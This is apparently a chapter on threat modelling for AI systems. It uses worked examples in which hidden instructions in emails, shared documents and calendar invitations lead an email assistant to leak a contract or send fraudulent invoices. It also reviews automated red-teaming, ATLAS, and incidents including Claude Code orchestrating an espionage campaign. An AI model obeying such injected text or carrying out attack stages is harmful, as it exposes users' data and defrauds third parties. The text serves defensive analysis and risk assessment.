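Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to begin with impact, although it comes last in the record. A team would first ask what harm could follow in the real world, then work backwards to the paths an adversary might take. They think starting from attack techniques is less likely to produce findings connected to real risks. They base this view on experience and don't compare operations that began in different ways.

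Knowledge of the system narrows the choice further. A small model may be unable to decode base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, so testing it with base64 instructions would probably waste time. The application also matters, because an LLM that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same LLM helping someone write stories.

Much red teaming therefore contains an outside-in step before the first attack, so the two approaches differ less than their names suggest. They still differ in what can enter the threat model. An outside-in analyst can keep a branch that nobody has tried, while an inside-out analyst first needs a path that worked.

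Red-team findings are only a partly independent check on a list of adversary goals. If the people who wrote the list also chose the tests, a goal they overlooked will probably be missing from both. The findings are still useful as a check because a test aimed at one harm can expose another. For example, a tester trying to steal a contract may notice that the assistant will also send messages to the user's contacts.

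### Turning findings into a threat model

Suppose a red team tests the email assistant, which can now also read shared documents and the user's calendar, and reports three successful attacks.

| | Email path | Document path | Invitation path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Business rival | Business rival | Fraudster |
| Way in | Hidden instruction in a stranger's email | Hidden instruction in a shared document | Hidden instruction in a calendar invitation |
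| What happens next | The assistant finds the contract and emails it to an outside address | The assistant finds the contract and puts its text into a web link, which the mail program opens automatically | The assistant emails a false invoice to the user's contacts |
| Weaknesses | The model obeys outside text; the assistant sends without approval | The model obeys outside text; the mail program opens links unasked | The model obeys outside text; the assistant sends without approval |
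| Impact | The user loses the deal | The user loses the deal | The contacts lose money |

The testers should write down the exact steps while they can still reproduce them, along with the model version, the settings and the number of failed attempts. Labelling comes next and takes some judgement. A tester stole the dummy contract, but it was an analyst who decided that a business rival would want a real one. The technique labels are less speculative, but "indirect prompt injection" fits all three attacks and doesn't show that they get out of the system differently. Labels help people look up and compare findings, but the analyst needs the individual steps to see how the paths connect.

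#### From one exploit to a class

The threat model should describe the class of attacks to which the email path belongs, because if a developer blocks only the exact sentence the tester used, the tester will rephrase it. Analysts can widen the class by varying the wording, the entry point, the tool the assistant uses or the resulting harm. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures offers ready-made classes.

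A class as wide as "LLMs can be fooled" doesn't help anyone design an assistant. A sensible choice is the widest class that a single defence could cover. In the video application, updating FFmpeg removed the flaw the testers had found. The developers also put the component in an isolated environment without access to network resources, which should limit the damage from the next flaw of the same kind.

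Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that an LLM given untrusted input may produce any output and may reveal any private information in that input. Three successful attacks could not prove this, but it is still a prudent design assumption because the next attacker can use different wording.

Generalising is harder for harmful content than for ordinary software flaws, which are usually reproducible and explainable. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that when a prompt gets a model to produce something harmful, testers have little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would have a similar effect. Testers have to experiment to find out which prompts belong to the same class.

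*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) offers a way to do this. It treats an agent as a graph whose nodes are models, tools, memory and people, and whose edges are the information that passes between them. Testers insert malicious content at a chosen node and watch what happens at later ones. This shows which components stop an attack and which make it worse, whatever happens upstream. With the email assistant, the testers could put a hidden instruction straight into the model's input, bypassing the spam filter. If the assistant still can't send the contract out, the team can worry less about ways past the filter.

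#### Joining the paths

The three findings share steps, so the analyst can draw them as one graph. Each finding has its own entry point, and all three include the step where the model follows a hidden instruction. From that step, the graph leads to three outcomes: the assistant finds the contract and emails it out, finds the contract and leaks it through a link, or emails a false invoice.

If any way in can lead to any ending, the graph contains 3 × 3 = 9 paths. The red team demonstrated three of these. The other six, such as a calendar invitation that makes the assistant email the contract out, are predictions. They take an inside-out analysis beyond what testers have already done, and they take little work to test because each step has worked at least once. A predicted path may still fail, for example because an invitation is too short for the instructions needed to find a contract.

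The analyst also has to record what each step requires. Otherwise the graph would include an impossible path in which the assistant emails out a contract it never found.

#### Finding the best cut

For each step, the analyst counts the paths that would disappear without it.

| Step to remove | Demonstrated paths cut (of 3) | Possible paths cut (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a hidden instruction | 3 | 9 |
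| The assistant searches older mail | 2 | 6 |
| The assistant sends email without approval | 2 | 6 |
| The mail program opens links automatically | 1 | 3 |
| The assistant reads strangers' emails | 1 | 3 |

The best step to remove would be the model's obedience to hidden instructions, but developers can only make this rarer. Among the steps that they can actually remove, no single one cuts every path. The problem is then to choose a set of steps S with the lowest total cost, such that every path contains at least one step in S:

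minimise Σ cost(s) over the steps s in S, with P ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every path P

Two pairs of changes meet this condition. The team could require the user's approval for every message and stop the mail program from opening links automatically, or it could require approval and remove the assistant's access to older mail. The two pairs do equally well on the graph, but the first is safer. An assistant summarising the morning's emails has several in view, so a hidden instruction in one could make it leak the others through a link without any search. The graph omits this path because the red team never tried it.

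The document path also corrects the earlier attack tree, in which the hidden-instruction branch fell to zero once the assistant could no longer send data out. A developer might have taken "send data out" to mean "send email", but the red team found another way for data to leave.

Larger graphs need a computer. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) applies the idea to an ordinary network test in which an LLM agent plays the attacker. An agent that works with lists would report the ten findings as ten rows. The graph reduces them to a small number of paths that need different repairs. To find the best places to cut, it uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a step v lies on the shortest routes between other steps:

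B(v) = Σ σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t), summed over all pairs of other steps s and t

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v. Two steps stood out, with scores of 54.5 and 50.0, and both were advanced stages of the intrusion. Closing one entry point would have been easy but would have left parallel paths open.

*Thinking in Graphs* treats a high score as a sign that a step lies on the most attack paths. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the formula leaves out longer routes and counts routes between every pair of steps, including routes that lead to no harm. For a graph as small as the email assistant's, counting the attack paths directly is better.

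### Automated red teaming

Attack graphs improve as testers find more paths, but people find them slowly. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe manual red teaming as costly, hard to repeat often and prone to missing some paths. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) explains the basic automated alternative, in which one model generates attacks, the testers run them against the target, and an evaluator judges which succeeded. Human testers still contribute creativity and a sense of what real users are likely to type.

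By 2026 software could handle much of the work around the attacks too. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present an agent from their company, Dreadnode. A person still supplies the goal, in ordinary language. The agent picks from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, and runs them. It then rates the severity of each finding, labels it against MITRE ATLAS and other frameworks, and writes the report. About 85% of its attacks succeeded against Llama Scout, a model that Meta released in 2025, without anyone at Dreadnode writing code for the test. Dreadnode says this kind of work used to take weeks and now takes hours.

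A high success rate can come from many versions of the same attack. *T-MAP* (2026) criticises earlier automated methods for usually looking for one attack that works instead of exploring the range of a model's weaknesses. It adds that the methods that did seek variety mostly worked with text and left an agent's sequences of tool use largely unexplored. Lack of variety is a serious shortcoming for threat modelling because a thousand rephrasings of the email path would add nothing to the graph.

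Researchers have responded by making coverage a goal in itself. *AutoPI* (2026) reviews several ways to do this. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method, uses a grid of harm types and attack styles and tries to fill every cell. ASPIRE counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. Google's pipeline for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google has not published coverage figures for it.

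*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports red-team results for OpenClaw, the personal assistant for which Van hamme and colleagues drew their attack trees. Its first 500 successful attacks included all 9 risk categories and all 12 attack strategies. Of the 108 possible combinations of category and strategy, the attacks covered more than 95 in one attack setting and more than 65 in the other, or roughly 88% and 60%. Looking at the categories alone would have suggested that the search was complete.

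Even a full grid covers only the harms and strategies that somebody thought to put on its axes. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had the same problem when they scored methods against a list of known threats. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) starts from outcomes. It generates situations in which an agent's sequence of tool calls ends in harm, then measures how many of them a test set includes. It doesn't assume a malicious user, so these situations can include an agent misunderstanding a complicated request. However, it can count only the unsafe situations it has generated.

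Automation therefore makes an attack graph denser and quicker to update, but it is less dependable for adding new kinds of harm to the graph. Bullwinkel and colleagues use their team's own automation tool heavily but still rely on people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and define new categories of harm. They also found that LLMs judge outputs well enough for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity. If the evaluator is wrong about what counts as a success, the threat model will be wrong too.

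### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into internal business systems at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test the company's systems. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through flaws in third-party software for sales, human resources, IT and administration, not through Claude.

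According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents took less than 12 hours to reach meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral concluded that weaknesses in everyday business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the fullest report of the company's account in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the AI systems' code or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access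 the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws.

The companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic said that the startup exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Both have something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the software company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Washington Post*. 凤凰网 reports that Stamos considered the problem significant and thought that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but acknowledged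 that everyone has difficulty with connected third-party software.

Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products. If so, the 12 hours probably cover only the part of the work that succeeded, and the two durations may not conflict. An analyst recording the effort the path took should include the failed days.

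The finding shows that a supplier's software can give an outsider access to an AI company's internal messages and staff records, so a threat model can include that path. Neither company described a path from there to the model weights. An analyst might reasonably add one as a branch to investigate, but nobody has demonstrated it. Other companies can't learn much about the exact weakness because Cathedral has not named the suppliers.

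### What a team doesn't find

The Cathedral case also shows the main limit of starting from red-team findings, which is that they depend on the team's scope, tools, time and skills. If Anthropic's programme had covered only its own software, and its account of the failed days is right, Cathedral would have had no intrusion to report, even though the suppliers' products would have been just as vulnerable.

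A red team's tools affect what it finds. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran 400 automated tests on one unchanging conventional target. With Gemini Flash-Lite as the attacker, 85% of runs fully succeeded. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in only 56%, but it took 98 different paths in 100 runs. A team that wants to confirm a known weakness would choose the more reliable attacker, whereas a team building an attack graph might prefer the more varied one. The program that ran the tests also affected the results, because it did not retry when Claude's servers were overloaded, which made Claude appear less capable than it was.

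Red teams tend to find more when they have more time. *AutoRedClaw* was still reaching new combinations of risk and strategy as it generated more attacks, so a team that stopped early would have drawn a smaller graph of the same system. Their findings also depend on skill. The chain that extracted private data from Microsoft's application began when someone thought of using uncommon languages, and a team without that idea might have stopped at the first refusal.

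Red teams are also limited by what they are permitted to do. Responsible testers stop before they cause real damage, as Cathedral says it did, so they often have to infer the last steps of an attack path and estimate its impact, even though they have demonstrated the first steps. An attack's success rate in tests is also a poor guide to how often real attackers will succeed, partly because success rates vary from one session to the next, as Srivastava and colleagues note.

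A team can show these limits by recording what it tried as well as what worked. For the email assistant, a report might list no successful attacks by email because the team sent 400 hidden instructions and none worked, and no successful attacks through calendar invitations because the team did not test them. Only the email tests give the developers any reason for confidence, and they should be less confident after somebody updates the model.

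## Starting from incidents and observed misuse

A red team can show that the email assistant will leak a contract, but not that any rival would try to get one that way, because the testers chose the goal themselves. Incidents show what real adversaries choose to do when they pick their own targets, use their own resources and risk prison. The best reason to start a threat model from incidents is that no exercise can supply this information.

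Incidents also show stages of an attack that testers usually have to infer. Cathedral, for example, says it accessed as little of Anthropic's data as possible. Real thieves take what they can, so investigators can see how the attack ends, including when it fails. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a few hackers used AI to attack at least nine Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority and the electoral institute. VentureBeat counts this as the second publicly disclosed cyberattack that Claude enabled. According to OODA Loop, a login screen stopped the hackers when they tried to move from ordinary computer networks to industrial systems. An analyst can record that this barrier held against this group, though a more skilled group might get past it.

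Analysts can look up attacks on AI systems in public catalogues and databases, but much of the evidence of misuse is in the records of the companies that provide the models.

### How MITRE builds ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit, started ATLAS with Microsoft in 2020 under another name and relaunched it in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. The catalogue is a grid in which each column lists the techniques that serve one tactic. MITRE took 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The two new ones are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending queries to holding the model's weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

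ATLAS also contains case studies, which resemble attack paths because each lists the techniques of a single attack in order. One describes a 2020 attack by Microsoft's own red team on an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, according to MITRE's own description in Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess*. That description is more accurate than the one from CyberDefenders, which calls the case studies real attacks on real systems.

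Companies supply much of the content in ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 of them, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The security firm Trend Micro contributed a case study about poisoning an AI model stored in the cloud. Its researchers found more than 8,000 exposed registries (stores of packaged software), 70% of which let outsiders change their contents. These figures don't measure how many registries anyone actually tampered with.

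Many of the entries on agents also began as research. Zenity, an agent security company, collected attack techniques from its own work and other published studies, and MITRE adapted them for ATLAS. One technique MITRE added in September 2025 is using an agent's own tools to send data out, which is how the rival steals the contract from the email assistant.

In that September 2025 release, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique) and 33 case studies. In the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders counted 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. EC-Council, a training organisation, gives a figure of 170 techniques for ATLAS, which appears to include sub-techniques.

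### Three levels of evidence

The September 2025 release also introduced a three-level label for the evidence behind each technique. The right-hand column below applies each level to the email assistant.

| Level | MITRE's criterion | An example that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique works in a research or academic setting | A researcher gets a model to obey an instruction hidden in a sample email |
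| Demonstrated | It works in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | A red team steals a dummy contract through a working assistant |
| Realised | A threat actor has used it in a real-world incident | A rival steals a real contract |

MITRE's release notes define the levels but don't give the number of techniques at each, and the totals from CyberDefenders and EC-Council aren't broken down by level either. Anyone can count them, because the level is a field in the data MITRE distributes and a filter on its website. The count is worth doing before quoting the size of ATLAS as a measure of danger, since the 170 entries include techniques that no known attacker has used.

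The labels have limits even when an analyst uses them properly. A single real case is enough to label a technique "realised", so the label doesn't distinguish a technique that one group tried once from one that criminals use every day. The label also applies to individual techniques, not to attack paths that combine them. If some attackers have hidden instructions in emails and others have made an agent search private files, both techniques are realised, but an attack that joins them might still be untried.

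MITRE sometimes analyses whole attack paths. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes an analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, the personal assistant that also features in the attack trees of Van hamme and colleagues. MITRE's team mapped each incident to ATLAS, drew the flow of the attack and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that the attackers relied on. Defenders can use a red team's findings in the same way to look for the best place to interrupt an attack, but MITRE started from incidents.

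### Looking for what ATLAS lacks

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal checked the ATLAS catalogue against other sources in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025). They assembled 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research literature. For the literature, they started with 14 well-known papers and used an LLM to write a search query, which returned 4,820 articles. LLM agents then extracted the attack techniques, the weaknesses and the stage of development each attack affected from a random sample of 300 articles.

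They report several threats that ATLAS did not cover, including stealing models through commercial LLM services, recovering training data that a model has memorised, and using a model's own comparative judgements to refine an attack on it until the attack works.

The comparison used a version of ATLAS with 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques, a little over half the size of the May 2026 version, so MITRE may have filled some of the gaps since. What counts as a gap also depends on how finely one divides attacks. For example, ATLAS already includes a case in which Microsoft's red team copied a model by querying it, and stealing an LLM through a commercial service looks like the same idea in a new setting.

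Foundjem and colleagues call all 93 threats real-world attack scenarios, but 55 come from papers, and many of those would count as feasible or demonstrated on MITRE's scale, not realised. Their study is therefore better evidence that ATLAS lags behind research than that it lags behind attackers.

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to maintain, should be closer to events. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives its size in March 2026 as 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. This includes harms that don't require an adversary, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or a face-recognition system contributing to a wrongful arrest. Foundjem and colleagues searched the database for attacks and got 254 results from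 2018 to 2024, but only 12 of their 93 threats came from it.

The details a threat modeller most needs are the least complete. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly every entry gives a title, a description, a date, the organisation using the system and the people harmed. The fields for the attacker's intent and the type of failure are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently. An analyst can find out that a chatbot leaked someone's data but may have to check the press reports to learn whether anyone caused the leak deliberately.

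### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Misuse leaves a different kind of record, because the adversary is a customer and the provider can see the requests. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic summarised what each user had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in ATT&CK at the time.

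Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up signals about the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Malware development was the most common specific technique, with 560 accounts (67%). About 65% sought help with disguising files or code, 56% with collecting data from a compromised computer, and 55% with disabling security measures. Far fewer used Claude once they were inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others). Attacks on cloud services and on the systems that manage company logins were also rarer than their importance in ordinary intrusions would suggest.

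Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that connection may come from the scoring, since they say lateral movement is among the activities with the highest risk weights.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose over the year, from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Observations of account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9% and of automated data theft by 6.2%, while observations of attack tool development fell by 12% and of phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that users with low or moderate skill were moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out with Claude's help.

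A provider can use findings like these directly in its threat model. Anthropic has changed its detection systems to look for the techniques associated with high scores. Its most capable models now block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, and security professionals can apply to a verification programme to keep using Claude for work that resembles an attack. The incident data suggested paying at least as much attention to the few attackers already inside somebody's network as to malware, which most attackers want. A team starting from adversary goals might have concentrated on malware.

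### The most dangerous actor looked ordinary

Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = 0.27) between the number of techniques an attacker used and the attacker's risk score. A straight-line relation with the number of techniques therefore accounts for only about 7% (r²) of the variation in risk. Technical skill was also only weakly correlated with risk (r = 0.28, after they removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself). The choice between the chat interface, the programming interface and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made no detectable difference.

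The extreme case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. VentureBeat describes the group as suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers and reports that Claude Code carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work against 30 targets. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

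The group stood out for building software that connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security-testing tools, so the model could carry out each stage, examine the results and decide what to do next. Most other users in the study asked for help with particular tasks.

A count of techniques doesn't capture this because it treats an attack as a set. Reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data theft form the same set whether one person spends a month taking those steps against a single company or an agent takes them against 30 organisations at once. The set doesn't record the order, speed or scale of the steps, or who chooses the next one. The same would happen with misuse of the email assistant. A fraudster who asks it for a single letter and posts copies by hand would be counted under "writes fraudulent messages", and so would one who gives it a list of pensioners and lets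 it write to each of them, read the replies and press the ones who seem willing to pay.

Catalogues built from past attacks list the steps that analysts have seen attackers take, so they can miss a new attacker who reuses the same steps but combines them differently. All 13,873 observations in the Anthropic study fit into ATT&CK, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI system that runs the whole sequence. An analyst who judged the danger by counting known techniques would have rated GTG-1002 a medium risk.

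Catalogues can be updated to cover new kinds of misuse, but with a delay. Guru and colleagues asked for new categories that span techniques and describe how an agent links them, and said Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE. Eleven months after Anthropic disclosed the campaign, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced a version of ATT&CK with new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with an entry for the breach in Mexico. New techniques help analysts label what an AI system did, but they may not help much with orchestration, which is a relation between techniques.

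In the meantime, a threat modeller can record what the catalogue omits. An attack graph already shows the order of the steps. It could also show who or what makes the decision at each step, how long the step takes and how many victims the attacker can handle at once. Those details would have distinguished GTG-1002 from the other cases.

### The Binance theft as an attack path

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI blames North Korea. The attackers used Binance's own AI system to get closer to the money.

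According to Binance's account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), a tampered download for developers, a fake recruitment process and the company's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that the attackers had access to engineers' computers for months, used an AI tool to reach the wallet systems, and made withdrawals for almost four hours.

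The two versions fit together if the attackers went from some engineers' computers through the AI tool to the wallet engineers' devices, and from there to the wallets. On that reading, an analyst could write the path as follows. The possible cuts are suggestions, and Binance may already have had some in place.

| Stage | What the attackers did | A possible cut |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Used a tampered developer tool and fake job interviews | Let engineers install only software that the company has checked |
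| Staying in | Kept access to engineers' computers for months | Look for unusual activity, and rebuild machines regularly |
| Moving closer | Used an internal AI tool to reach the wallet engineers' devices | Keep the AI tool away from any device that can reach the wallets |
| Stealing | Withdrew funds for almost four hours | Delay very large withdrawals until a second team approves them |

Writing out the path guards against blaming a single cause. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the theft to employees' "vibe coding", the habit of having AI write software from plain-language requests. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert takes the broader view that the theft exposed risks from fake interviews as well as failures in workplace AI security. The first stages of the path were ordinary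 intrusion and the third involved an AI tool, so an analyst who considered only one kind of attack could have missed part of the path.

An analyst working forward from the incident asks what else shares the weakness. An internal AI tool often has access to many colleagues' files and machines, and those colleagues trust its output. An intruder who controls the tool can exploit both that access and that trust. A stolen login, tampered code and hidden instructions are different ways to gain control, and each needs a different repair. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. Those measures deal with this intrusion, but the next intruder could still use the AI tool in the same way unless Binance has also reduced what the tool can access.

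The incident also adds a branch to the email assistant's attack tree, because none of the four actors listed earlier starts inside the user's company. If all staff have the assistant, someone who has taken over one employee's laptop could use it to reach another employee's mail. The rival might prefer that route to a hidden instruction from a stranger, since the assistant has more reason to trust a colleague.

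This account has gaps that are harder to fill than those in a red-team report. Cathedral could be asked about its days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software, but the people who robbed Binance are unlikely to explain which routes they tried first, which failed or how much the operation cost them. The victim has to reconstruct the path from the remaining traces, and it has a reputation to protect when it publishes the result.

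### Attacks that nobody reports

An attack reaches an analyst as an incident record only if someone notices it, understands it and is willing to disclose it. Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks on AI systems go unreported. A company whose assistant leaked a contract may never find out, or may find out and prefer to keep the leak private.

The filters don't affect all stages of an attack equally. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) studied 44 groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare between 2017 and 2024. They ranked 333 techniques by how much attention defenders should give them, and no reconnaissance technique reached either of the top two tiers. They attribute this to missing data, because attackers' earliest moves leave the fewest traces and lead to the fewest published reports, and they advise defenders not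 to ignore reconnaissance.

Another result from Rahi and colleagues shows how easily such data can mislead. Initial access fell from 9% of recorded technique use to zero over the period, although attackers still have to get into a hospital's network before they can do anything inside it. Rahi and colleagues suggest that attackers switched to methods that leave fewer traces, such as using valid accounts, and acknowledge that under-reporting could also explain the fall. Their dating method may also have contributed. They assigned each technique to the year in which ATT&CK first documented a group or campaign using it, so a common way of getting in would count only once, in an early year.

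Reports also arrive late. Five of the healthcare campaigns lasted 517 days on average, and Rahi and colleagues treat this figure as a minimum because a campaign enters ATT&CK only after someone has publicly attributed it. An analyst who relies on such records may be planning against methods attackers used a year and a half ago. That delay might be tolerable for a hospital's old servers, but an AI agent could have a new model and several new tools by then.

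### One company's view

The Anthropic study avoids some of these problems, since a provider doesn't have to wait for a victim to come forward. But Anthropic can see only what people ask Claude to do. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) on their own computer leaves no record with any provider. In the study, 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, which may reflect what Anthropic offers as much as what attackers prefer.

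Even for Claude's users, Anthropic sees only part of each attack. The low figure for lateral movement could mean that few attackers got that far, that they used other tools once inside, or that Claude refused to help. Bans could also lower the figure, because an attacker whose account is closed while they are still writing malware will not appear in the data for later stages. The 6.5% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of attackers who reach a second machine.

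Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because their records had enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK. This is a sensible way to get usable data, but it favours attackers who reveal a lot. A careful attacker who splits the work into innocent-looking requests across several accounts would be less likely to be included. It is also less surprising that every observation fitted ATT&CK, since the accounts were chosen partly because their activity could be matched to it.

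### Better detection can look like growth

The rise from 33% to 56% is the study's most worrying figure, and Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed to it. A short calculation shows how much it would have to contribute to explain the whole rise. The observed ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts depends on the true ratio and on how likely Anthropic is to catch and document each kind:

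observed ratio = true ratio × (capture rate for higher-risk accounts ÷ capture rate for low-risk accounts)

With the more precise figures of 33.5% and 56.1%, the observed ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from 0.50 to 1.28, or about 2.5-fold. If the true mix of users had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become 2.5 times better at capturing higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones within a year. That would be a large improvement, so at least part of the rise is probably real. For example, if the relative capture rate had improved by half, the true ratio would still have risen by about 70%.

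The scores include the model's contribution, so a real rise can occur because Claude became more capable, even if its users did not change what they asked for. Potential victims are worse off whether the model or its users changed, but the remedies differ. Guru and colleagues also state that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but their evidence is a change in shares, which could happen even if the total were falling.

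The next study of this kind will be harder to interpret. Anthropic has since tuned its detection to look for the techniques that accompany high scores, so it should catch more high-risk accounts next year even if nothing else changes.

ATLAS has a similar problem. Its case studies went from 33 to 57 in eight months, but over roughly the same period MITRE made it easier to submit them, moved to monthly releases and started a rapid-response process for new incidents. Cunningham and Dotter rightly present these changes as improvements to the catalogue, but the changes also make the number of entries an unreliable measure of how fast attacks on AI systems are increasing.

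## Combining goals with discovered paths

A team can use a list of adversary goals to work out which outcomes would do the most damage, including ones that nobody has yet brought about. Red-team findings and incidents show what somebody can do to a system like theirs today. One reason to combine outside-in and inside-out threat modelling is that the results of each can expose mistakes in the other.

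*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contains a mismatch of this kind between two estimates of the chance that an AI system could take over a company's network. Multiplying estimates for the separate stages of the attack gives 0.084, whereas results from a simulated network give 0.60, about seven times as much. The paper leaves the difference as an open question. Part of the answer may be that the simulation was easier than a real attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the attacker in its simulations starts with access to the network and faces no defenders. The two estimates would agree if an attacker had a 0.14 chance of both getting in and avoiding defenders, since 0.60 × 0.14 = 0.084. A team with only one of the estimates would have no reason to check the 0.14 figure.

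Neither kind of evidence is reliable enough to automatically overrule the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests can understate the danger when testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. It adds that incident reports rarely show whether AI or something else caused a trend.

### Google DeepMind's framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) sets out a detailed way to combine adversary goals with discovered attack paths. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted tests that would show whether a model makes serious cyberattacks cheaper. Their framework covers the misuse of AI against other people's computers but not attacks on AI systems themselves.

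Rodriguez and colleagues began with what attackers had done. They used Google's Threat Intelligence Group's catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. An attempt could be as minor as looking up a published software flaw or making a fraudulent email more persuasive, so the figure is not a count of attacks. They added records of real breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

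They then reduced this material to seven types of attack chain:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page for other visitors' browsers to run

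They chose attack chains that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. Counting common attacks is inside-out work, but judging which ones AI could make worse requires looking ahead, as an outside-in analyst does.

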